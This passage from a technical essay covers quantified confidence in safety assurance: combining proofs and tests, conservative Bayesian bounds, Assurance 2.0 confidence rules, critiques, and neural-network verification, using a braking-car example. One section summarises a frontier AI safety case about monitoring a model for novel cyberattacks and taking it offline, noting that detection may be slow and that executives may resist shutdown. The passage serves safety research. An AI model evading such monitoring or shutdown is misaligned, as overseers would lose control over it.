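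| Specification wrong, system perfect | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Specification wrong, system imperfect | 0.16 | 0.0285 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1 | 0.4685 | 0.60 |

Only an imperfect system built to a wrong specification can now make the claim false. If the oracle is right, such a system has an average chance of 0.178 of passing all the tests, which leaves a probability of 0.16 × 0.178 = 0.0285. Only 0.37 per cent of that 0.0285 belongs to systems that fail on more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The doubt is therefore 0.0285 × 0.0037 / 0.4685, or about 0.00022.

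If the oracle is wrong, the tests provide no evidence, so all of the 0.16 remains. Systems that fail too often account for 37 per cent of it. The doubt is 0.16 × 0.37 / 0.60, or about 0.098.

The doubt with the proof alone is also 0.098. The same 4,602 clean tests therefore either cut the doubt by a factor of more than 400 or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the oracle shares the specification's mistake. Even a modest chance of a shared mistake removes most of the benefit. If a wrong specification comes with a wrong oracle one time in ten, the formula gives a doubt of about 0.012, more than 50 times the figure for an oracle that never shares the mistake. Engineers who already have a proof would probably gain more from building an oracle independent of the specification than from running more tests.

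Littlewood and Wright also give an example they call reasonably plausible, in which verification is slightly fallible. The proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and so do the tests alone. Together they leave a doubt of 0.045, just over a third as much.

However, the beliefs behind this example are less plausible than they first appear. They imply that the oracle is right in 71 per cent of cases where the specification is wrong but in only 38 per cent of cases where it is right, the opposite of what one would expect. If the dependence is equally strong in the other direction, with the same overall chances of error, the formula gives a doubt of about 0.091, so adding the tests removes only a quarter of the doubt left by the proof. In another of their examples, where errors in the specification and oracle tend to occur together, the doubt is 0.12 with the proof, 0.074 with the tests and 0.062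 with both. Adding the tests therefore halves the doubt left by the proof, while adding the proof removes only about a sixth of the doubt left by the tests.

### How a successful proof can lower confidence

The model also produced a result that surprised its makers. Clean tests and a successful proof can each increase confidence by themselves, and yet adding the proof to the tests can reduce it. In their numerical example, this happens as follows:

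1. The assessor is almost certain that the specification is right, but thinks that even a right specification leads to a perfect system only about 1 time in 100. Confidence that the system meets the 1-in-1,000 limit is 0.80.
2. The system passes 10,006 tests, and confidence rises to 0.9996.
3. Verification then succeeds. If the specification is right, this is a surprise, since perfect systems are rare and an imperfect one would almost certainly not have passed. If the specification is wrong, it is no surprise, because the model lets every system pass. Success is about 90 times more probable with a wrong specification than with a right one, so doubt about the specification rises from 0.0004 to 0.037.
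4. The assessor believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so doubt about the oracle also rises to 0.037.
5. A wrong oracle would have passed any system. The 10,006 clean tests therefore count for less than before, and confidence falls to 0.967.

With the proof alone, confidence would have been 0.966, so the tests add almost nothing to it. The reasoning is defensible. If a program that everyone expected to have faults passes verification easily, a sensible engineer might check whether the specification was too weak. But the example depends on extreme beliefs, and Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold all of them. They take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. The assumption that a wrong specification lets every system through was meant to be cautious, but it also makes the effect stronger.

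They found no example of the reverse, where a proof raises confidence and clean tests then lower it. They suspect that this is impossible in their model but have not proved it. They did find a case in which 19,921 clean tests raised confidence only from 0.67018 to 0.67025.

Clean tests provably never reduce confidence that the system is perfect. A perfect system passes every test, whether or not the oracle is right. Clean tests therefore remove none of the probability that the system is perfect and may remove some of the probability that it is not.

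### After one failed test

A single genuine failure affects a claim of perfection much more than thousands of successes do. If a test reveals a fault of a kind that the proof was supposed to exclude, the probability of perfection falls to zero. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that the argument then rests only on testing. To support the 1-in-1,000 claim with 99 per cent confidence, the engineers would need 6,635 successful demands alongside the failure, instead of about 4,600 with no failures.

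A test failure casts doubt on a proof only if it contradicts the property proved, so a proof that a program handles memory safely remains valid if the program returns a wrong answer. The engineers should also check that the test oracle did not raise a false alarm, a possibility that Littlewood and Wright's model leaves out. If the failure is genuine and contradicts the proof, then the specification was wrong, the analysis had a gap, or the prover accepted something false.

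Researchers are less clear about what engineers may claim after a repair. Littlewood and Rushby say that a failure in the final tests invalidates the claim of perfection and that the engineers must replace the whole component. Bloomfield and Littlewood allow that the old proof and evidence that the repair worked might together restore some confidence in perfection. That seems reasonable if the engineers can trace the failure to one wrong line in the specification, correct it and run the proof again, but they should be less sure of the other lines than before.

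After a failure and repair, starting the tests again from zero is less cautious than keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair made no difference. Salako and Muhammad (2025) discuss a 1997 rule that takes the second approach in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands give a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 will also be clean. After one failure, the rule requires 9,229 demands in total. Even if the failure came on the last of the original 4,602 demands, the engineers would need another 4,627, which is 25 more than if they had started again.

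### Calculating with fewer beliefs

Littlewood and Wright's full model needs twelve numbers from the assessor, some about things few people have ever thought about. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs from the assessor, and finds the worst result across all prior distributions that fit them.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) opens with the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, which originally had to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and a review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Some people in the discussion seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

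To see whether they could, suppose an assessor has doubt *x* that the probability of failure is below *y*, and no other beliefs about it. In the worst case, the system fails with probability exactly *y* if the claim is true, and on every demand if it is false. The overall probability of failure is then

*y*(1 − *x*) + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

The assessor needs 99.91 per cent confidence for this to be no more than 1 in 1,000 when *y* is 1 in 10,000.

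A little testing helps a great deal. An assessor who is 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 2,000 can claim only 0.0105 before testing, because in the worst case there is a 1 per cent chance that the system always fails. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case falls to 0.000573. Further tests help much less, because the assessor's belief allows the true figure to be exactly 1 in 2,000, and no number of clean tests can bring the worst case below that.

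A proof can remove this limit by giving the assessor reason to believe that the system may be perfect. Suppose the assessor adds a 50 per cent prior probability of perfection to the same belief. After 4,602 clean demands, the formula of Bishop and colleagues gives a worst-case failure probability of about 1 in 22,000, eleven times better than the limit without the proof. The tests make it unlikely that the system fails often, and the proof supports the possibility that it never fails. *Assurance 2.0* uses this general approach to estimate how long a system will run without a critical failure.

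Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) report in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that, in the worst case, even infinitely many tests without failures would not make the assessor more confident that the system is perfect. An imperfect system might fail so rarely that no test campaign could distinguish it from a perfect one. The possibility of such a system weakens a claim of perfection but not a claim about the failure rate, so the two claims have different worst-case priors. Salako and Muhammad conclude more generally that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim, set of observations and statistical model.

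Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest replacing perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that the system will probably never fail during its life. For example, a reactor protection system with a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 has about a 99 per cent chance of never failing if it faces two demands a year for 50 years. Engineers lose little in practice by claiming quasi-perfection instead of perfection, and tests can support the claim.

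More cautious priors require more testing. Salako and Muhammad compare the uniform prior with the worst prior that agrees with it about only three ranges of failure probability. For the same 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 46 demands, the uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free demands, while the worst prior requires between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they draw the boundaries between ranges. An assessor who has stated very few prior beliefs may find that no amount of testing is enough after a failure. If the only stated belief is a probability of perfection, one failure rules out perfection, and the worst case is then a system that fails almost every time, however many successes are on record.

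That last result is hard to accept for a system that has failed once in a million demands, but it follows because the calculation uses only the beliefs the assessor has stated. If the evidence supports it, the assessor can address this by stating another belief, such as the probability that an imperfect system would still be very reliable.

These calculations also assume that test results are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative approach to tests that may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. For the car, 4,602 stops on one track in one week would probably be correlated, since the brakes, weather and road surface would hardly vary.

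### A second channel that might be perfect

The probability of perfection is also useful for systems with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. At Sizewell B, the computer-based system and the simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor. Assessors cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two such channels to get the probability that both fail, because a demand that is hard for one may also be hard for the other.

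Littlewood and Rushby show that they can multiply if they use a different property of the simpler channel. Let *p*A be the probability that channel A fails on a demand and *p*B the probability that channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, which requires A to fail and B to be imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. B is either perfect or imperfect for its whole life, so if *p*A and *p*B are known, a failure of A on today's demand reveals nothing further about B. The two events are then independent, and

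P(system fails) ≤ *p*A × *p*B.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and the estimates may depend on each other. If A fails in testing, for example, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood requirements that B shares. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* that some common mistake defeats both channels. The bound becomes approximately *C* + *P*A × *P*B, where *P*A and *P*B are the assessors' estimates. With 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for A's failure and 1 in 100 for B's imperfection, it is

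0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000.

Half of that comes from *C*. If better tests and a better proof reduced the other two figures to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, more evidence about either channel barely lowers the bound, and engineers would do better to look for mistakes that both could share. Littlewood and Rushby consider that *C* might be as low as 1 in 10 million, but they choose a higher figure to cover any dependence between the estimates as well.

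Another method does not assume that the assessors' beliefs are independent. If they are 95 per cent confident that *p*A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 per cent confident that *p*B is too, they can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. Littlewood and Rushby describe the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Quoting the figure of 1 in 100 million without the 15 per cent doubt would be misleading.

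A second channel can also do harm by acting when it should not. In a reactor, this causes an unnecessary shutdown, and the loss may be little more than financial. In the car, a backup that could apply the brakes by itself would add another way for H3, braking without cause, to happen.

In the car as designed, the failure probabilities of the detector and controller add rather than multiply, because a failure of either is enough for the car to hit the pedestrian. If the detector fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters and the controller has Rushby's 0.00021 chance of being imperfect, the upper bound on their combined failure probability is 0.00121. Even if the proof of the controller were certain, the bound would fall only to 0.001.

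## Calculating confidence across a whole argument

The bound on the braking car's failures combined only two figures, one for the detector and one for the controller. A full assurance argument can contain hundreds of claims, and many of them have no failure rate. For example, an assessor may be 95 per cent confident that a review found every serious mistake in a specification. To calculate confidence in the top claim, someone has to decide how confidence in the evidence affects confidence at each step of the argument.

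Bloomfield and Rushby published a method for calculating confidence across a whole argument in December 2025, as part of their Assurance 2.0 framework. It uses only elementary probability, and they argue that it withstands the best-known criticism of earlier methods.

### Logic, then defeaters, then numbers

Under Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate nothing until the argument has passed two other checks.

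The assessors begin by checking the argument's logic. Each step has a parent claim, one or more subclaims and often a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step is sound. In the car's argument, a sideclaim might state that H1, H2 and H3 are the only credible hazards. The subclaims and the sideclaim should together guarantee the parent claim. Evidence can't guarantee a claim, so at the bottom of the argument the assessors judge whether it is strong enough to treat the claim as true. They do this partly by comparing how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false.

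Next, they refute each defeater or accept it as a negligible risk. Small concerns can add up, so ten minor warnings from an automatic code checker might be acceptable, but a hundred would not be.

The car's argument still has four open doubts, so it would get no confidence figure. That seems right, since a precise number for a broken argument would mislead. From here on, we assume the engineers have done the missing work.

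Some uncertainty would still remain, and it affects the risk. Suppose the engineers claim that the car fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters and are 90 per cent confident in their argument. If the argument is wrong, they think the figure could be 1 in 50. The overall probability of failure is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029,

almost three times what they claimed. Bloomfield and Rushby also want numbers for comparing one argument with another, and for deciding how much effort a less critical system deserves.

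### Rules for combining subclaims

Calculating confidence in a step with one subclaim takes three numbers. Suppose assessors are 80 per cent confident that the tests reached the required coverage of a program. They are 95 per cent confident in the inference from coverage to the useful claim, that the program contains no unreachable code. They are 90 per cent confident in the sideclaim that the testers measured coverage on the executable code. Their confidence in the useful claim is then 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684.

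Confidence is harder to calculate for steps with several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the subclaims' confidences, or add up their doubts, at every step. Both methods lower confidence in the parent claim with each extra subclaim, because it is one more thing that could be false. This makes no sense when the extra subclaim is another reason to believe the same thing, so the new method has different rules for different relationships between subclaims.

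They derive most of the rules from one picture. Imagine every situation that might be the case, for all the assessors know, with a probability attached to each. A subclaim covers some of these situations, meaning that it removes any concern about them. For two subclaims *A* and *B*,

confidence in the parent = confidence in *A* + confidence in *B* − overlap,

where the overlap is the probability of the situations that both cover. Without the subtraction, these situations would count twice.

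Diverse subclaims each support the whole parent claim, but in different ways. If they are independent, *A* covers the same proportion of *B*'s situations as it does of all situations, so the overlap is the product of the two confidences. The formula then simplifies to

doubt in the parent = doubt in *A* × doubt in *B*.

If *B* is contained in *A*, the overlap equals the confidence in *B*, so the combined confidence is just the confidence in *A*. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this rule, except as a cautious fallback when assessors can't show that two subclaims are independent.

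Partitioned subclaims deal with separate parts of the problem, so there is no overlap and the confidences simply add. Assessors normally judge each subclaim within its own part, which means that they must first multiply by that part's share of the risk. Suppose one hazard by itself accounts for 60 per cent of the risk, another by itself for 30 per cent, and everything else, including both at once, for 10 per cent. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90, 95 and 80 per cent, the parent gets

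0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.905.

A sideclaim states that the parts are separate and complete. Confidence of 99 per cent in it lowers the result to 0.896.

Cumulative subclaims describe a sequence in which each stage depends on the earlier ones. All the subclaims must be true, so assessors multiply confidence in the first by confidence in the second given the first, and so on.

The table applies these rules, and the two older ones, to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the cumulative rule, Bloomfield and Rushby assume that confidence in the second subclaim is 0.89 given the first, and confidence in the third is 0.95 given the other two.

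| Rule | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts: all must be true, and the doubts may be related in any way | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Product: all must be true, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative: each depends on the earlier ones | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, with equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
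| Partitioned, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.255 + 0.16 | 0.865 |
| Contained: the strongest covers everything | the largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Diverse: each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

The same three judgements can therefore lead to any figure from 0.55 to 0.997. Choosing the wrong rule could distort the result far more than a small error in any input.

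Suppose the three figures are the engineers' confidence that they have dealt with H1, H2 and H3. The diverse rule is clearly wrong here, because a good detector does nothing to stop the car skidding on a wet road. For arguments over hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby use the partitioned rule, which gives 0.85 or 0.865. But if the car is adequately safe only when all three hazards are under control, confidence in the top claim can't exceed the 0.8 confidence that H3 (braking without cause) is under control, whatever the weights.

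The partitioned rule works when the parts are alternatives, such as the next journey being by day or by night. Bloomfield and Rushby come close to this by treating two hazards as three situations (each hazard alone, and both together). The weighted average is then the chance that the system copes with a situation drawn at random in proportion to its risk. This is useful, but most people mean something stronger when they call a car safe.

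### Testing plus static analysis

Suppose engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, but their tests fall a little short of the required coverage. They add static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The tests give them 95 per cent confidence in the claim, and the static analysis gives them 90 per cent. The diverse rule multiplies the remaining doubts, 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent.

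The rule assumes the two methods are independent. If the engineers are only 90 per cent confident of that, they multiply again to get 0.9 × 0.995, or about 89.5 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

In fact the result is worse than that, because the tests alone gave 95 per cent. Adding favourable evidence has lowered the calculated confidence. This happens because the multiplication gives no credit at all to cases in which the sideclaim is false. But if the two methods turn out to share their blind spots, the engineers still have the tests. Using the contained rule for those cases gives

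0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905,

or about 99 per cent. The figure of 89.5 per cent is a safe lower limit but a poor estimate.

The diverse rule can also be too generous, because it doesn't account for what the engineers believed beforehand. Suppose they were already 80 per cent confident, or odds of 4 to 1. The tests alone raise the odds to 19 to 1, a factor of 4.75, and the static analysis alone raises them to 9 to 1, a factor of 2.25. If the two methods make mistakes independently, together they raise the odds to 4 × 4.75 × 2.25 = 42.75 to 1, or 97.7 per cent. The remaining doubt is 2.3 per cent, more than four times what the rule gives, because the rule counts the initial 80 per cent twice. With an initial confidence of 50 per cent, the two calculations nearly agree.

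### A frontier AI example

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Evaluators can't test in advance for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. The developer therefore claims that it would take at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. The claim has three subclaims:

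- monitoring detects every such attack within one day;
- the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection;
- the model is offline within one day of the safety case failing.

A sideclaim states that the stages follow one another without delay.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assume confidence of 48, 81 and 56 per cent in the subclaims. Multiplying these gives about 22 per cent, and 80 per cent confidence in the sideclaim lowers that to 17 per cent. The cautious rule adds the doubts instead, giving 0.52 + 0.19 + 0.44 = 1.15. Since doubt can't exceed 1, confidence is zero.

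This was before the new rules existed, but Bloomfield and Rushby have since reworked the example and got the same 22 per cent. The stages are cumulative, and Bloomfield and Rushby take the later figures to assume that the earlier stages worked. Multiplying the figures therefore gives an exact result, and low confidence in a long chain of doubtful steps is justified.

To reach 95 per cent for this small fragment, each of its seven inputs would need about 99.3 per cent confidence. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard to achieve, especially when an input is a forecast of what executives would do in a crisis. Whole arguments are much larger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published arguments averaging 110 pieces of evidence. If all 110 had to hold and were independent, each would need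 about 99.95 per cent confidence to reach the same 95 per cent overall. As with counting doubts, a team could also raise its score by leaving things out.

The figures may be more useful for deciding what to investigate. Barrett and colleagues consider two defeaters, that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks and that executives might resist shutting down a profitable model. Refuting the first would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17 to 25 per cent, while refuting the second would raise it only to 20 per cent. For each defeater, they add this gain to the probability that the defeater is correct, then divide the sum by the effort of investigating it. With their illustrative inputs, the first scores 1.38 and the second 0.85, so they would investigate detection first.

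The car's engineers could use something like this to choose between measuring the brakes and testing at night. The formula needs improvement, though, because it adds the gains to the probabilities, and the gains are so much smaller that they barely affect the score unless the team chooses weights to compensate. Multiplying the two instead would put detection ahead by about four to one.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the inputs less subjective. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated language model, the roles of different experts. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of the copies' answers and tried again, for up to five rounds. The copies estimated a 67 per cent chance that developers' reluctance to shut down is a real problem, and this estimate varied by only about 6 percentage points across ten runs of the procedure. On 100 general forecasting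 questions, the procedure's forecasts were better calibrated than those of people on the site Metaculus. But copies of one model can all make the same mistake, so the small variation between runs gives little reassurance that the 67 per cent estimate is accurate.

### Other methods

**Dempster-Shafer theory** lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. A reviewer might assign 0.6 to the detector being adequate and 0.1 to it being inadequate, and leave the remaining 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief that it is false, is 0.9. The theory distinguishes evenly balanced evidence from no evidence, whereas an ordinary probability of 0.5 could mean either.

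Researchers disagree about how to combine several sources of evidence. If neither testing nor static analysis provides any evidence against the claim, Dempster's original rule gives 99.5 per cent for the example above, the same as the diverse rule. The methods give different results when evidence conflicts. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to treat conflicts as defeaters and resolve them before calculating anything, so they see no need for the extra mathematics.

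Subjective logic is a related method that divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes rules for carrying these opinions through a whole argument, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the approach to systems already in operation.

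Bayesian networks, such as Littlewood and Wright's model of proof and testing, can represent dependence between subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend them for steps where the dependence is complicated. Someone has to draw the network by hand, because an argument diagram does not show which subclaims could fail together.

Networks are also hard to check, even when they are small. In Bloomfield and Rushby's four-variable example, a faulty program has a 5 per cent chance of passing its tests if the test oracle is correct and a 30 per cent chance if it is not. They report an overall chance of 33 per cent, which is impossible because it must lie between those two figures. The rest of their printed figures give about 14 per cent. They invented the inputs for illustration, so no conclusion depends on the result.

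*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) labels each claim true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a numerical confidence. Assessors may call a claim true or false only if the evidence points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the method was sound. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, unless they can treat it as an assumption that somebody will control. If the justification for a step is not true, the conclusion is uncertain, even if all its subclaims are true.

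One example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that it finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. In tests, the tool did as well as experts who looked at the same photographs. But nobody has settled whether experts find more cracks up close than in photographs, so the top claim is uncertain.

This seems a better answer than a number, because it shows the engineers which comparison they still need. The weakness is that most large arguments will contain something uncertain, so most top claims will get the same label. Hafver and colleagues reply that nobody should accept an argument while uncertainties remain. They show how to turn their rule into probabilities but advise against it, because the numbers would look more precise than the knowledge justifies. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

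*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) is a small language for describing confidence in words, based on fuzzy sets. It has nine suggested levels, from "reject" to "certain". A fuzzy set allows partial membership, so a judgement can be partly "high" and partly "very high". For each step, the user writes a rule that others can read, such as giving the parent the lowest level among its children, or roughly their average. Diemert developed the method further in his 2026 dissertation, which includes rules that depend on live data from a system in use.

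Confidence levels expressed in words may be easier to interpret than decimals, but the user still has to choose between taking the lowest level and taking the average. With 19 strong subclaims and one weak one, that choice determines the result, just as it does with numbers.

Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate that, for an argument with about 350 elements, *Certus* would take 13 hours, a Bayesian network 14 and a Dempster-Shafer method 26. They did not time anyone; most of each total comes from their assumption that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes. The Dempster-Shafer method takes longer mainly because it requires two such judgements per item. If a careful judgement took an hour, the Bayesian network would need more than 130 hours.

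### The case against quantification

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced each method's published example and then changed it slightly to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for this test.

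Several methods let good evidence hide bad evidence. In one example with 21 hazards, the evidence about a single hazard changes from good to very bad, but the calculated support for the system's safety falls only from 0.801 to 0.765, which still counts as acceptable. When Graydon and Holloway then describe 19 of the other hazards as one broader hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the figure drops to 0.079.

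Another method scores the trustworthiness of a hazard log based on whether someone independent checked it, whether attendance records exist, and whether information about the staff's competence is available. Because the method doesn't assess what the competence information shows, a log could earn the highest score even if its author and its checker were both documented as incompetent.

A Bayesian-network method by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng can give implausibly high confidence that a system is safe, even when there is almost no confidence in the hazard analysis. In one example, the argument is that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 99.9 per cent confidence that the list is complete, the method gives 89.996 per cent confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway lower confidence in the list to 0.1 per cent (which Bloomfield and Rushby quote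 as 0.01 per cent), confidence in safety falls only to 86.404 per cent.

Graydon and Holloway object that nobody has shown that safety engineers get trustworthy results from these methods, though they do not claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong. Only two of the twelve methods had been assessed empirically, one in an experiment with 31 master's students and the other in a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Neither study compared the calculated confidence with how safe real systems turned out to be.

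### Does the new method escape?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method is not open to these counterexamples. They are right about the hazard list. Their method treats the list's completeness as a sideclaim, so it multiplies confidence in the subclaims by confidence that the list is complete. If confidence in the subclaims is 90 per cent, confidence in safety is 89.9 per cent when confidence in the list is 99.9 per cent, and 76.5 per cent when it is 85 per cent. If confidence in the list were close to zero, the argument would fail the logical check and its confidence would not be calculated.

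This does mean that the result depends heavily on how complete the hazard list is, which is still very hard to estimate.

The reply about hidden bad evidence is less convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a very weak subclaim would fail the logical check, and in the extreme examples it would. But suppose an argument has 20 hazard subclaims, 19 with 99 per cent confidence and one with 70 per cent. An assessor might well accept the last as "true", since the framework's users set the threshold. The equal-weight average is then 97.6 per cent, although the chance that all 20 subclaims are true is at most 70 per cent.

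Bloomfield and Rushby expect the calculation to draw attention to weak subclaims, and it will if people read the figures lower in the argument. They also suggest keeping the older rules as supplementary checks, though it would be safer to require such a check. The older rules would work well here, since the product is 58 per cent and the sum of doubts gives 51 per cent.

Graydon and Holloway's point about splitting hazards applies to averages too. If two subclaims have confidence of 95 and 50 per cent, their average is 72.5 per cent. Replacing the stronger one with ten narrower subclaims, each at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because real arguments divide naturally and narrower subclaims would have different confidences. A better reply is that the weights should reflect the risk. If the ten new subclaims share the weight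 of the old one, the average stays at 72.5 per cent.

None of this meets the demand for evidence, because a method can handle a set of counterexamples and still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar results, and whether systems with low calculated confidence have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report no such tests. They recommend their method only as an additional tool, with logic and defeaters as the main criteria. Present evidence supports little more than that, and the decision to put a system into service should not rest on calculated confidence alone.

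### One score for unlike evidence

A more basic objection is that a single confidence score would be the wrong output even if it were calculated perfectly. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that formal proof, statistical evidence and field observations differ fundamentally in strength, so engineers should not combine them into one score. They want engineers to record what each piece of evidence depends on and where it stops applying.

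One practical reason to record how the parts of the argument depend on each other is that systems change. If the car's engineers retrain the detector, they have to repeat its tests, but the proof about the controller still holds as long as a report of "25 m" means the same as before. Engineers can use the recorded dependencies to work out what to repeat, which they couldn't do from a single score of 0.9 for the whole car.

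Bloomfield and Rushby would probably accept much of this. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which builds on Assurance 2.0, cites their view that confidence cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement. Their method also keeps the argument from which the number is calculated. The objection is strongest against reporting only the top figure, which a busy manager is likely to ask for.

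Zheng and colleagues do not yet have a replacement, and describe a framework for combining unlike evidence as a research objective. Whoever decides whether to sell the car will still have to weigh the proof against the tests, with or without a formula. A reasonable compromise is to report a range and the weakest input. For the three confidences in the table, assuming the hazard list is complete, "between 0.55 and 0.8, with braking without cause the weakest point" would be more useful to an assessor than 0.865.

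## What a proof covers when a component is learned

Anyone who weighs the car's proof against its tests needs to know what the proof covers. This is harder when part of the system is learned, because engineers use the word "proof" for three different results:

- A **network proof** concerns the learned component itself. It might establish that small changes to an image do not change the detector's answer.
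- A **contract proof** concerns the system around the component and assumes that the component meets a stated contract. The car's braking proof is a contract proof.
- A **monitor proof** establishes that a monitor and a simple fallback keep the system safe whatever the component does.

### Network proofs

Most network proofs concern robustness. Suppose the detector correctly finds a pedestrian in a photograph *x*₀. Engineers choose a small number ε and try to prove that

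for every image *x* in which no pixel differs from *x*₀ by more than ε, the detector still finds the pedestrian.

Verification tools usually start with the range of values each pixel can take, calculate the range of each neuron in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. If even the lowest possible output counts as "pedestrian", the proof is complete.

The ranges are often too wide to show whether the property holds. For example, a toy network might have one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two neurons, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). Its output is 1.5 minus the sum of the two neurons, and it reports a pedestrian if the output is above zero. Each neuron can reach 1, so the ranges allow an output as low as −0.5, even though the neurons can't both be above zero at once. If the tool splits the problem at *x* = 0, one neuron is zero in each half, so the output is at least 0.5 and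 the proof succeeds. A real network may need a huge number of splits, so the tool can run out of time.

Even a successful proof covers only images in which each pixel differs from one photograph by at most ε. If the pedestrian takes a step or the camera tilts slightly, many pixels change by far more than that. Somebody also has to supply the photograph and the correct answer, because a detector can be perfectly robust without being correct, for example by never reporting a pedestrian. Only data can show whether the photographs resemble what the car will encounter on the street.

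### Why "pedestrian" has no specification

Engineers would prefer to prove that the detector finds every pedestrian. To state this formally, they would have to define which arrays of pixel values are pictures of pedestrians. Nobody knows how to write such a definition, and anyone who did could program it directly instead of training a network. Engineers use labelled examples instead, which leave open what the detector should do about a person on a poster or a child half hidden by a parked van. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the lack of specifications as the reason safety analysis is hard for systems that rely on learned perception.

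Some learned components don't have this problem. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers could write ten properties in terms of physical quantities. Such properties are harder to write for the car's detector because its inputs are pixels.

One way to avoid this problem is to train a second network to draw the pictures. In one set of test problems, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. Engineers can now state precisely the property that the estimate is close to the requested distance. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, and somebody still has to show that these include what a real camera would record.

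### The limits of network verification

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how current tools performed on problems that each combine a network, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two. A tool can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or fail to settle it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182.

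The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Size | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vehicle pictures from a generator | 0.5 to 68 million parameters, 5 inputs | The estimated distance is close to the requested one | 8 | 12 | 1 |
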